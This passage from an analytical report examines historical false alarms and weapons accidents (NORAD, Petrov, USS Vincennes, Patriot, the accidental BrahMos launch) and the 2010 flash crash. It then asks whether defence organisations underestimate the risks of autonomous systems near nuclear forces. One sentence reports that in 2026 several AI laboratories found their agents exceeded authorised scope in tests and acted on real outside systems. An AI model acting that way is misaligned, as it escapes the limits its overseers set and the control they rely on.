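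Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from an attack. But GAO, testifying about the false alarms in 1985, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither judgement covers what the Soviet Union might have done if it had seen the bombers preparing. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

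Officials blamed the chip, which cost 46 cents. But Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and GAO emphasized the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings more than the chip. The chip's failure caused an alarm because NORAD tested its lines by sending blank attack warnings.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The designers of the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites chose orbits that viewed American missile fields from a shallow angle, partly so that a missile's exhaust would appear against black space and not be confused with sunlit cloud. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported one missile launch and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite, the sun and high clouds over the missile field had lined up, and the system registered reflected sunlight as missile exhaust.

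Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain.

Petrov had no authority to launch a nuclear strike, although in some popular accounts he refuses to do so. His job was to assess the satellite warning and pass it to his superiors, who would probably have waited for radar confirmation. His judgement still mattered, because US-Soviet relations were very tense after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded to a confirmed warning.

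The evidence is also much thinner than for the American alarms. The records of the Soviet inquiry are not public, so the story is based mainly on interviews with Petrov and the recollections of a retired general, Yury Votintsev, from the 1990s.

Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles can expose a false alarm only when the alarm shows a small attack. It would have failed at NORAD in 1979, where the screens displayed a simulation of a full-scale attack. Officers there had to check the display against working sensors.

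### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

The US Navy developed its Aegis combat system mainly to protect aircraft carriers on the open ocean from massed Soviet missiles. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was using it in the crowded Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats beneath a civilian air route. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

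The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the Pentagon's first account supported them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reached very different conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts.

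| | First Pentagon account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Movement | Diving | Climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The Vincennes' Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misread its altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Fogarty attributed these misreadings to the stress of combat. People still often describe the disaster as a computer mistaking an airliner for a fighter.

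The equipment's design probably made mistakes easier. The main radar screen did not show speed or altitude, so an operator had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. Some later analysts also suspect a mix-up over track numbers. The system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a plane that was descending. Officials blamed the crew but also promised to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

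The identification signal is harder to reconstruct. Civilian and military aircraft both transmit a signal called Mode III, but only military aircraft transmit Mode II, which the crew remembered seeing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the ship picked up a Mode II signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and that an operator wrongly matched it to the airliner. The fact-checking site Snopes reports that the consoles showed only Mode III coming from the airliner. In both accounts, the airliner did not identify itself as a military aircraft, and both can be true, since a signal from the airfield would not appear in the airliner's data.

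The crew sent seven warnings on emergency frequencies and took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was most likely to hear them. David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate *Sides*, saw that the aircraft was climbing and not using a targeting radar, and judged that it was no threat.

The *Vincennes* incident is a better example of people overlooking correct data because they expected an attack than of machine failure. The proposal to keep a person in charge of an autonomous weapon assumes that the person will correct the machine, but the crew of the *Vincennes* should have used the machine's data to correct their own mistake.

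### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its designers expected heavy attacks that might leave crews little time to think, so much of its operation is automatic. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, it operated mostly among friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks.

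A small error rate matters more when real targets are rare, as with the drone that mistakes puddles for vehicles. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false. With 900 real missiles over the same number of flights, fewer than one warning in 200 would be false. A system's warnings can therefore become much less trustworthy in a new war even if it misjudges aircraft at the same rate.

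On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for an identification signal, received none and fired in self-defence.

The British inquiry named several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radar missile was too broad because it covered weapons from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and reacting quickly, and had included little about false alarms. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from information that other units had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed.

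On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's later account, the crew did not intend to fire, but an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was still set to fire automatically.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This fits the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn measured in their aircraft-identification experiment. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a sensible reason to fire quickly, because a real anti-radar missile would have hit them within moments.

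### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it tracked the missile, which came down near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the country, after a flight of less than seven minutes.

India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed them. In a later court case, the Air Force said the crew had known that the missiles' combat connectors were attached but had failed to stop the launcher's commander from carrying out an unsafe act.

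No one has identified learned behaviour as a cause of the accident, and the Indian missile flew normally after launch. The accident is still relevant because a weapon from one nuclear-armed state landed in another by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate. It announced the incident the next day, protested and asked for a joint investigation, which India refused.

Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. The two countries were not in a military crisis, and a single unarmed missile landing in a rural area looks little like the start of a war. India's silence would have been much more dangerous in May 2025, when its missiles were hitting Pakistani airbases. India's first explanation was also misleading, so Pakistan would have had good reason to doubt a similar one in wartime.

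### Trading programs in the flash crash

The best-documented accident involving interacting automated systems happened in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators published a joint report on the crash that September.

Regulators traced the U.S. stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 to a program that an investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers,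 and the programs together drove the price down even though each was following its own rules.

The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

An exchange can halt all trading programs at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no neutral authority can pause the vessels of two rival navies, and a sinking can't be undone. Regulators investigating the 2010 flash crash could also collect records from all the main traders. After a clash at sea, each government would hold only its own records and would probably keep them secret. Even with the traders' records, people still disagree about what caused the crash. The exchange's owner disputed how much one large sale had mattered, and in 2015 American prosecutors accused a British trader of contributing to the fall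 with fake orders.

Testing the selling program alone would not have revealed the problem, because the problem depended on how other firms' programs reacted. The chase between two patrol vessels in the earlier example would similarly arise from how the vessels reacted to each other.

### Inference from near misses

None of these military accidents is known to have involved machine learning. In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and acted on real outside systems. Those cases involved learned systems in unfamiliar settings, but they were neither military nor nuclear.

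The older cases are most informative about machines working outside their design conditions. A Patriot battery surrounded by friendly aircraft would have faced the same shortage of real targets even if its software had learned to recognise missiles from data. The cases are less informative about how easily people would notice a learned system's mistakes. The faulty chip in 1980 produced nonsensical numbers, which helped officers dismiss them, but a neural network that mistakes a timber truck for a missile launcher may give a plausible answer.

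Official explanations of false warnings can also become more certain over time. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon falsely indicated that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Two days later, he wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object now looked less likely. But the reports by Hart and Goldwater and later by GAO listed a falling rocket body as the cause. Investigators may have found new evidence by then, but neither report describes any.

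#### Missing cases

NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. Its staff guessed that these occurred two or three times a year. A brief false warning on 28 May 1980, apparently an early sign of the faulty chip, did not become public until 2012. Many US false alarms are known partly because Congress investigated them and archives later released the documents. Very little is known about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan, which may be due more to secrecy than to a lack of false alarms.

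Rescues by people are also more likely to be remembered than rescues by machines. Petrov became the subject of films, but an automatic system that prevents a collision may leave only a line in a maintenance log. The US Air Force says that software that pulls fighters out of dives has saved at least ten pilots, but few people outside aviation have heard of it. Suppose people catch 20 machine errors and machines catch 20 human errors, but half of the rescues by people become known and only a tenth of those by machines do. A historian would find ten rescues by people and two by machines, and might wrongly conclude that people are five times as useful.

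Human judgement was only one of the safeguards in the famous false alarms. Brown credited both the officers and the separate sensor feeds they read. Without those feeds, the officers would have had much less reason to doubt NORAD's display in 1979.

#### Which safeguards faced a test

Hart and Goldwater's counts make it possible to see how far the alarms went. Between January 1979 and June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that were not threatening. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. (GAO also counts the alarm of 6 June as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) put it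 below that level on the day.)

Officers therefore had a lot of practice at dismissing weak warnings. The more senior conferences dealt with only four alarms, and as with the four wartime attacks on nuclear-related targets, four good outcomes rule out only failure rates above about 50%. No false warning in this period tested the president's decision, so the thousands of dismissed signals are good evidence about the early checks but cannot show how reliable that final decision would be.

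The accidents that killed people all happened during combat, while the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened in peacetime. The crew of the *Vincennes* had about as much time as NORAD's officers did in November 1979, but the crew was already under attack and expected further attacks, so lack of time does not fully explain the difference. This supports the earlier calculation, in which a state in a crisis is much more likely to believe that an accident is an attack.

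On the other side, NORAD also had false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when fear of war was at its height, and they did not lead to an attack. However, officers could check those sensor warnings against other information, while the captain of a damaged missile submarine might have no second source.

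## Whether defence organisations underestimate the risk

NORAD's officers were good at dismissing false warnings partly because they had seen so many weak ones. Defence organisations have far less experience of using machine-learning systems near a rival's nuclear forces, and critics argue that these organisations underestimate the danger. This criticism can mean several things. Suppose a navy plans to send autonomous vessels to follow a rival's attack submarines.

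- The navy may not know the technical limits. Its staff believe that a vessel that can recognise submarines in one sea can recognise them in any other.
- It may know the limits but misjudge how often they matter. Its staff expect one misidentification a year, and there are twenty.
- It may judge each vessel alone and miss the effect on the rival's nuclear decisions. Its staff correctly expect twenty misidentifications a year but count them only as wasted missions, although each one leaves a vessel following a missile submarine.
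- It may accept the risk knowingly. Its admirals expect the mistakes, understand how the rival may react and send the vessels anyway, because the rival is building its own.

Accepting a known risk is different from underestimating it, and needs a different remedy. Better tests can correct false beliefs about error rates, but they won't change the minds of officers who already know those rates and accept them.

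### Knowledge of the technical limits

American defence organisations have written a good deal about how hard these systems are to test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. The department's staff who oversee earlier stages of testing then produced the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and the department completed another guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). The Defense Science Board (2024) reported difficulties in testing software-intensive weapons and new technologies, and wanted testing to extend beyond the process of buying a weapon.

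These documents are strong evidence that the Pentagon's specialists are aware of the problem, though they don't prove that anyone follows the guidance. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Department of Defense web page by the same staff, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for it are still emerging.

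This fits the 2019 judgement of Horowitz and colleagues that technical experts in the American defence community understood the weaknesses of machine learning fairly well. They cited a 2017 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, and a 2015 Air Force study. These studies are good evidence of what specialists knew, but they provide little evidence about the admiral who approves a deployment or the sailor who supervises the vessel.

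Johnson is less confident about the wider defence community. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, he argues that the public, policymakers and defence communities all misjudge what military AI can do, largely because of exaggerated portrayals such as Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Officials guarding against a machine that rebels may overlook an autonomous vessel that misjudges its distance from a hull because meltwater has bent the sound. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar complaint about Elon Musk's warnings of a third world war.

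The explanation is plausible, but Johnson does not measure how films affect defence officials. The films could also have made officials more careful, especially about nuclear launch. The subject drifts easily even in Johnson's own account, which moves from ordinary errors to superintelligent machines and to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that overruns the universe to make paper clips.

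Surveys of military personnel give some direct evidence about people outside the technical offices. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed several hundred American troops who directed air strikes from the ground. In results published in 2019, they found that the troops generally preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted drones, especially when friendly forces were close to the enemy. Paul Lushenko, who later worked with Simmons-Edler on the risks of military AI, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval war colleges. In 2023 he described a "trust paradox", in which officers could distrust AI-enabled weapons and still support using them.

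Neither result suggests blind trust in machines. Lushenko's is closer to officers knowingly accepting the risk, since those who support a weapon they distrust presumably have another reason for wanting it. But questionnaire answers may not predict behaviour on duty. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software, and Horowitz and Kahn found that a little knowledge of AI made people more prone to automation bias. Macdonald and Schneider also asked about drones with human pilots, so their respondents may have disliked the pilot's distance from the battlefield more than the technology.

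### Estimates of how often failures occur

An organisation can know that a system is brittle without knowing how often it will fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tight coupling means that a fault spreads before people can intervene. Adding a safety device does not always help, because the device is another part that can interact with the rest.

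Two groups of autonomous vehicles that return each other's fire within a minute form a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A single slow vessel that reports home twice a day is less tightly coupled, since someone could in principle stop it before a mistake led to anything worse. Perrow's theory therefore applies better to some of these systems than to others. It also gives no accident rate, so it can't show that a particular navy's estimate of the risk is too low.

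Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's ideas on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared them with high reliability theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely for long periods if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for that theory, because everyone involved knew how much harm an accident could do, but Sagan still found a long list of near misses.

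During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in a scheduled test, although it had fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles there. Soviet observers might have mistaken the test for an attack. Johnson cites the launch as a case of officers following a set procedure without asking whether it still made sense.

Sagan's argument about learning is the most relevant to underestimation. A near miss reveals a weakness, but the people responsible, who may fear blame, can present it as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy keeps the details from outsiders who might disagree. NORAD had no records of its computers' false messages before June 1980, which is consistent with this account. Organisations may also fix the fault they have found and leave similar ones in place. A separate test centre would have prevented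 NORAD's false alarm in 1979, but not the ones that a faulty chip caused the next year.

A defender of high reliability theory can answer that none of Sagan's near misses led to a nuclear explosion in war, so some safeguard worked. Both sides can accept this history and still disagree about how much of it was luck. Sagan studied forces that people operated, but his account of blame and secrecy probably applies to autonomous vessels too. However, a vessel that survives an incident leaves data behind, and engineers can reconstruct events more easily from those data than from a tired officer's memory.

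#### Demonstrations and test ranges

Organisations also learn about new systems from demonstrations, which suppliers often help to arrange. Suppose a vessel completes 95% of missions in calm open water and 60% near a coast. Its maker has a strong incentive to hold the demonstration in open water, where the chance of five successes in a row is 77%, compared with 8% near a coast. Even if the demonstration were honest, a navy that saw five successful runs in open water and then sent the vessel inshore would greatly overestimate its reliability there.

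Independent testers are supposed to correct such impressions. The most senior ones in the Pentagon work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose staff check whether weapons work under realistic conditions. They have been frank about what they cannot yet test. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report published in March 2026, describes several gaps in testing that matter for autonomous systems near nuclear forces.

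The US Navy cannot properly evaluate its torpedoes and anti-submarine equipment until it has a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. Test ranges need more jammers, of more kinds, to represent a modern enemy. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic-warfare equipment. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems, and people with the skills to collect and analyse enough data to quantify the risk of AI-enabled ones. It also says that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them.

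The office was asking for resources, so it had a reason to list every shortage. But these gaps are where distribution shift is likely to be worst. A navy without a realistic submarine for trials can't easily measure how often an autonomous vessel will mistake one submarine for another. Technical measures of a system's performance also may not match how well it does in operations (CNAS, 2025).

An organisation that lacks test data may overestimate or underestimate the risk. If it is cautious, it could assume the worst about conditions it has not tested. But the office that manages a weapons programme usually has an incentive to underestimate the risk, because it has to keep to a budget and a schedule, and an untested condition produces no bad result to report.

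To check whether it underestimates failures, a programme office could write down the failure rate it expects before each trial in new conditions, and testers could compare that figure with the result. An office that repeatedly predicted 2% and got 15% would be underestimating the failure rate.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered drastic cuts that would leave the office with 30 civilian and 15 military posts (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to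 troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |
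| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

In an August letter, members of the House and Senate armed services committees give a higher starting figure of 126 posts (U.S. Senate, 2026). That figure also comes from GAO, which seems to have counted posts in more than one way. Within weeks, the office lost about two-thirds of its civilian posts by the lower count, or about three-quarters by the higher one. It later regained some.

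The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell too, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes for every civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and just under four by January 2026. The January ratio is close to the one before the cut only because the list is a third shorter. GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors, so the staff cut does not explain all of the reduction.

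The ratio also does not measure the loss of expertise. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports gaps in electronic warfare, the field that deals with jamming. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that managed the data had to stop work.

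These employees warned that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. The members of Congress and Military Times attribute this warning to GAO, but GAO's summary attributes it to the staff. The staff know the work best, but they had also just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to oppose the cut. As Military Times points out, this is a risk, and nobody has confirmed a case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

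DOT&E's staff also feared that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on this route were on the office's oversight list, according to the U.S. Senate letter. That would matter for autonomous vessels and drones if the services buy them this way, but the figures do not show how many of the 110 projects involve autonomy.

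Outsiders may also find it harder to learn what the testers discover. The members of Congress complained that by 31 July 2026 all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online on 17 August and that the Pentagon had only removed the links to them. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. A list of faults in American weapons could help an enemy, but it could also help an officer in another part of the American armed forces who is about to rely on one of those weapons.

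#### What auditors look for

GAO's other audits address speed as well as caution. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies and made 13 recommendations, partly so that the Pentagon could field weapons sooner. The policies for most major purchases largely left out one of those practices, involving testers early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that some programmes began on a rapid route with immature technology, which then delayed them.

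In a public summary of a classified 2025 report on the US Navy's autonomous vessels, GAO warned that the Navy could fail to meet the fleet's urgent needs. Navy officials said that unclear responsibilities for robotic systems were causing inefficiency and confusion. GAO was mainly concerned about delay, but the accidents with American drone boats in 2025 suggest that such confusion could also be dangerous.

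These audits support the view that the Pentagon has trouble measuring how well new weapons work. None estimates how often a learning-enabled system fails in unfamiliar conditions or examines how a failure might affect a nuclear-armed rival.

### Effects on an opponent's decisions

Operational testers judge weapons by their effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. All four concern whether a weapon does its job for the side that owns it. If a vessel follows the wrong submarine, testers may record a failed mission under effectiveness, but they have no obvious way under these criteria to record that the rival's captain thought he was under attack.

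A programme office that counts only lost vessels can greatly underestimate the expected damage from a system's failures, even if its failure estimates are perfect. Suppose a navy can save $20 million a year by choosing a cheaper navigation system that causes ten extra incidents a year near missile submarines. If each incident has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear war, and analysts put the damage from such a war at $10 trillion, the expected damage is 10 × 0.000001 × $10 trillion, or $100 million a year. That is five times the saving, but the office will still choose the cheaper system because it leaves out the damage from war. These figures are invented, and no one could measure the one-in-a-million chance.

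The offices that buy conventional drones and the commands that plan nuclear operations have different responsibilities, and secrecy limits what they can tell each other. An engineer who works on an underwater vehicle may not have clearance to know where a rival's missile submarines patrol, or how American planners expect the rival to respond if one is damaged or sunk. This separation is a reasonable precaution against spies, but it also means that engineers may never discuss the vehicle's failures with the people who understand what those failures could lead to.

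Safety advice can also take too narrow a view of risk. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. This makes sense on a test range, where an uncrewed boat can sink without killing anyone. But having no crew aboard does much less to limit the possible harm when the boat is near another country's submarine.

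Johnson finds a similar omission in military doctrine. He writes that American and Chinese defence analysts know about the risks of escalation between nuclear powers, but that neither country's doctrine addresses how an opponent might respond to escalatory behaviour. Both countries instead tend to assume that they can contain a conflict through "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at each higher level of fighting. If both plan this way, each may expect the other to back down. Johnson's account is the most direct published support for the idea that defence organisations know the general danger but leave out the opponent's reaction. But it is one scholar's reading of doctrine from around 2020, and governments also consider these risks outside doctrine.

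#### Guidance on AI in nuclear command

In 2025 Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that "there is no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on whether and how the Pentagon should use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*). The federation had held a workshop on the subject that February. Its report (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) concluded that the government had no guidance to manage or constrain such uses, and said that few topics were as poorly understood outside very narrow communities.

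Wolfsthal needed the qualifier "as far as we can tell" because detailed guidance on nuclear command could well be classified. The administration did have a general policy, which a senior official described to Politico as support for human control over nuclear weapons. But Wolfsthal and his colleagues found no guidance on uses short of launch, such as sorting warning data or suggesting options to a commander.

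The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that several bodies write a common method for assessing these risks, including US Strategic Command (which is responsible for nuclear operations), DARPA and the agency that maintains American warheads. The number of bodies suggests that responsibility for the problem is divided. Even an excellent method might not cover a conventional vessel that follows a missile submarine by mistake, because the vessel is not part of nuclear command.

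Some people inside the defence community connect AI with escalation. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of a temptation to skip sustained evaluation of AI systems when adoption is rapid. They argue that commanders may then act on a system's outputs instead of conditions on the ground, which raises the risk of escalation. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, where Giordano heads a centre on strategic deterrence and a programme on disruptive technology. Defence analysts at RAND have also studied how an opponent might react, using a war game with autonomous forces. It is much less clear whether such work affects decisions about which vessel to buy or where to send it.

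### Knowing acceptance and the 2026 AI strategy

Rivalry can lead two governments to accept a danger that both have estimated correctly. Suppose a state gains 4 points of military advantage by fielding autonomous vessels early, and its rival loses 4. Each early deployment also adds to a shared accident risk, which lowers both states' scores by 2. If neither deploys early, both score 0. If only one does, it scores +2 and the other −6. If both do, the advantages cancel out and each scores −4.

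Each state is better off hurrying whatever its rival does, so both end at −4 when they could have had 0, even though neither has misjudged the accident risk. Johnson warns of this kind of pressure, writing that states might compromise safety and verification standards to gain a first-mover advantage. He thinks the greatest risk is the premature adoption of unsafe and unverified AI in decisions about nuclear use.

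The clearest official statement of such a trade-off is the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war.

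Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. He ordered measures of progress that include how quickly units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test a model in conditions its developers did not anticipate.

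This is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leadership has given up some assurance of reliability for speed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. If he is right, too much caution is also dangerous, because a weaker military may fail to deter a war.

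The strategy is weaker evidence about nuclear risk. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models for staff and planners, although it also covers autonomy and Swarm Forge, a project on fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. "Imperfect alignment" could mean AI systems that do not do what people intend, or offices that have not yet agreed with one another. The board cannot waive tests that Congress has required by law. Hegseth also wanted frequent experiments with operators, which could reveal some failures sooner than a formal test years later, but only in places where operators can experiment safely.

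An official needs some idea of a risk's size to accept it knowingly. The unclassified strategy doesn't estimate how often AI systems might fail or mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annexes may cover both. The public text shows that Hegseth knowingly accepted that some systems would be imperfect, but not that he considered what an imperfect system might do near another country's nuclear forces.

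### Evidence from other countries

Most of the detailed evidence is American, partly because Congress has auditors and a testing office that publish their findings. This could make the United States look more careless than countries that reveal less.

Chinese defence experts also seem aware of the technology's limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI for a 2024 study and found concerns about several obstacles, including whether commanders could trust the systems. According to Johnson, fear of a disarming American strike has led China to focus on ensuring that its warning systems do not miss a real attack. A system designed mainly for that purpose will tend to produce more false alarms, so this could be another risk that a government accepts because it feels insecure.

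In its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the British government to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. This is evidence of concern among legislators, and it relates far more to nuclear launch than to conventional vessels near submarines.

India dismissed three officers over the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The officers may well have been at fault, but dismissals can make people less willing to report the next near miss, which is relevant to Sagan's argument about learning. Russia's conduct in Ukraine is more informative than its official statements. If Ukrainian investigators are right, Russian units have sent drones that choose their own targets into towns, with no radio link to call them back. That suggests considerable tolerance for error in a conventional war, but it does not show how Russian commanders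 would treat such drones near American nuclear forces.

### Reasons to think critics overestimate the danger

Nuclear organisations have strong reasons to be careful. Horowitz and colleagues noted that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, and doubted that risk-averse bureaucracies would be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations. They also pointed out that automation has a good record in some other dangerous settings, including airliners and nuclear power stations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. As he is a retired American general, his view also reflects thinking within the armed forces.

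Critics also have incentives, because researchers who study a danger are more likely to get attention and funding if it looks serious. The Federation of American Scientists held its 2025 workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The findings may still be right, but they need the same scrutiny as a manufacturer's claims of success. Much of the academic argument also dates from 2019 and 2020, when AI systems were far less capable of handling unfamiliar situations than the best systems of 2026.

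A government may overestimate the danger of a computer that launches missiles, which hardly anyone proposes to allow, while underestimating the danger of a surveillance vessel that loses track of its position.

### Which meaning the evidence supports

The claim that defence organisations don't know the technical limits of autonomous systems is the least convincing, at least for American specialists, who have described those limits for about a decade. There is moderate evidence that defence organisations misjudge how often the limits matter. Their testers lack realistic submarines, jammers and data, and in 2025 the Pentagon made testers' work harder. But no published comparison of expected and actual failure rates shows that officials' estimates are too low.

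The most relevant way defence organisations may underestimate the risk is by failing to consider an opponent's nuclear decisions. Published test criteria and doctrine provide some evidence of this failure, though secret assessments could weaken the case. The 2026 strategy is good evidence that Pentagon leaders knowingly accept less reliable AI in exchange for speed. They may therefore have accepted the risk of unreliable AI without estimating the risk that involves another country's nuclear forces.

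## Safeguards and agreements, and the evidence that they work

An autonomous system's mistake can lead to nuclear use only through a chain of steps, from the initial failure to someone's decision to use a nuclear weapon. A safeguard can act on any of these steps, and halving the probability of one halves the overall risk if the probabilities of the others stay the same. Some technical safeguards have a good record in aircraft, but most agreements between states about AI are too new or too vague to have a record.

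### Limits on area, time and targets

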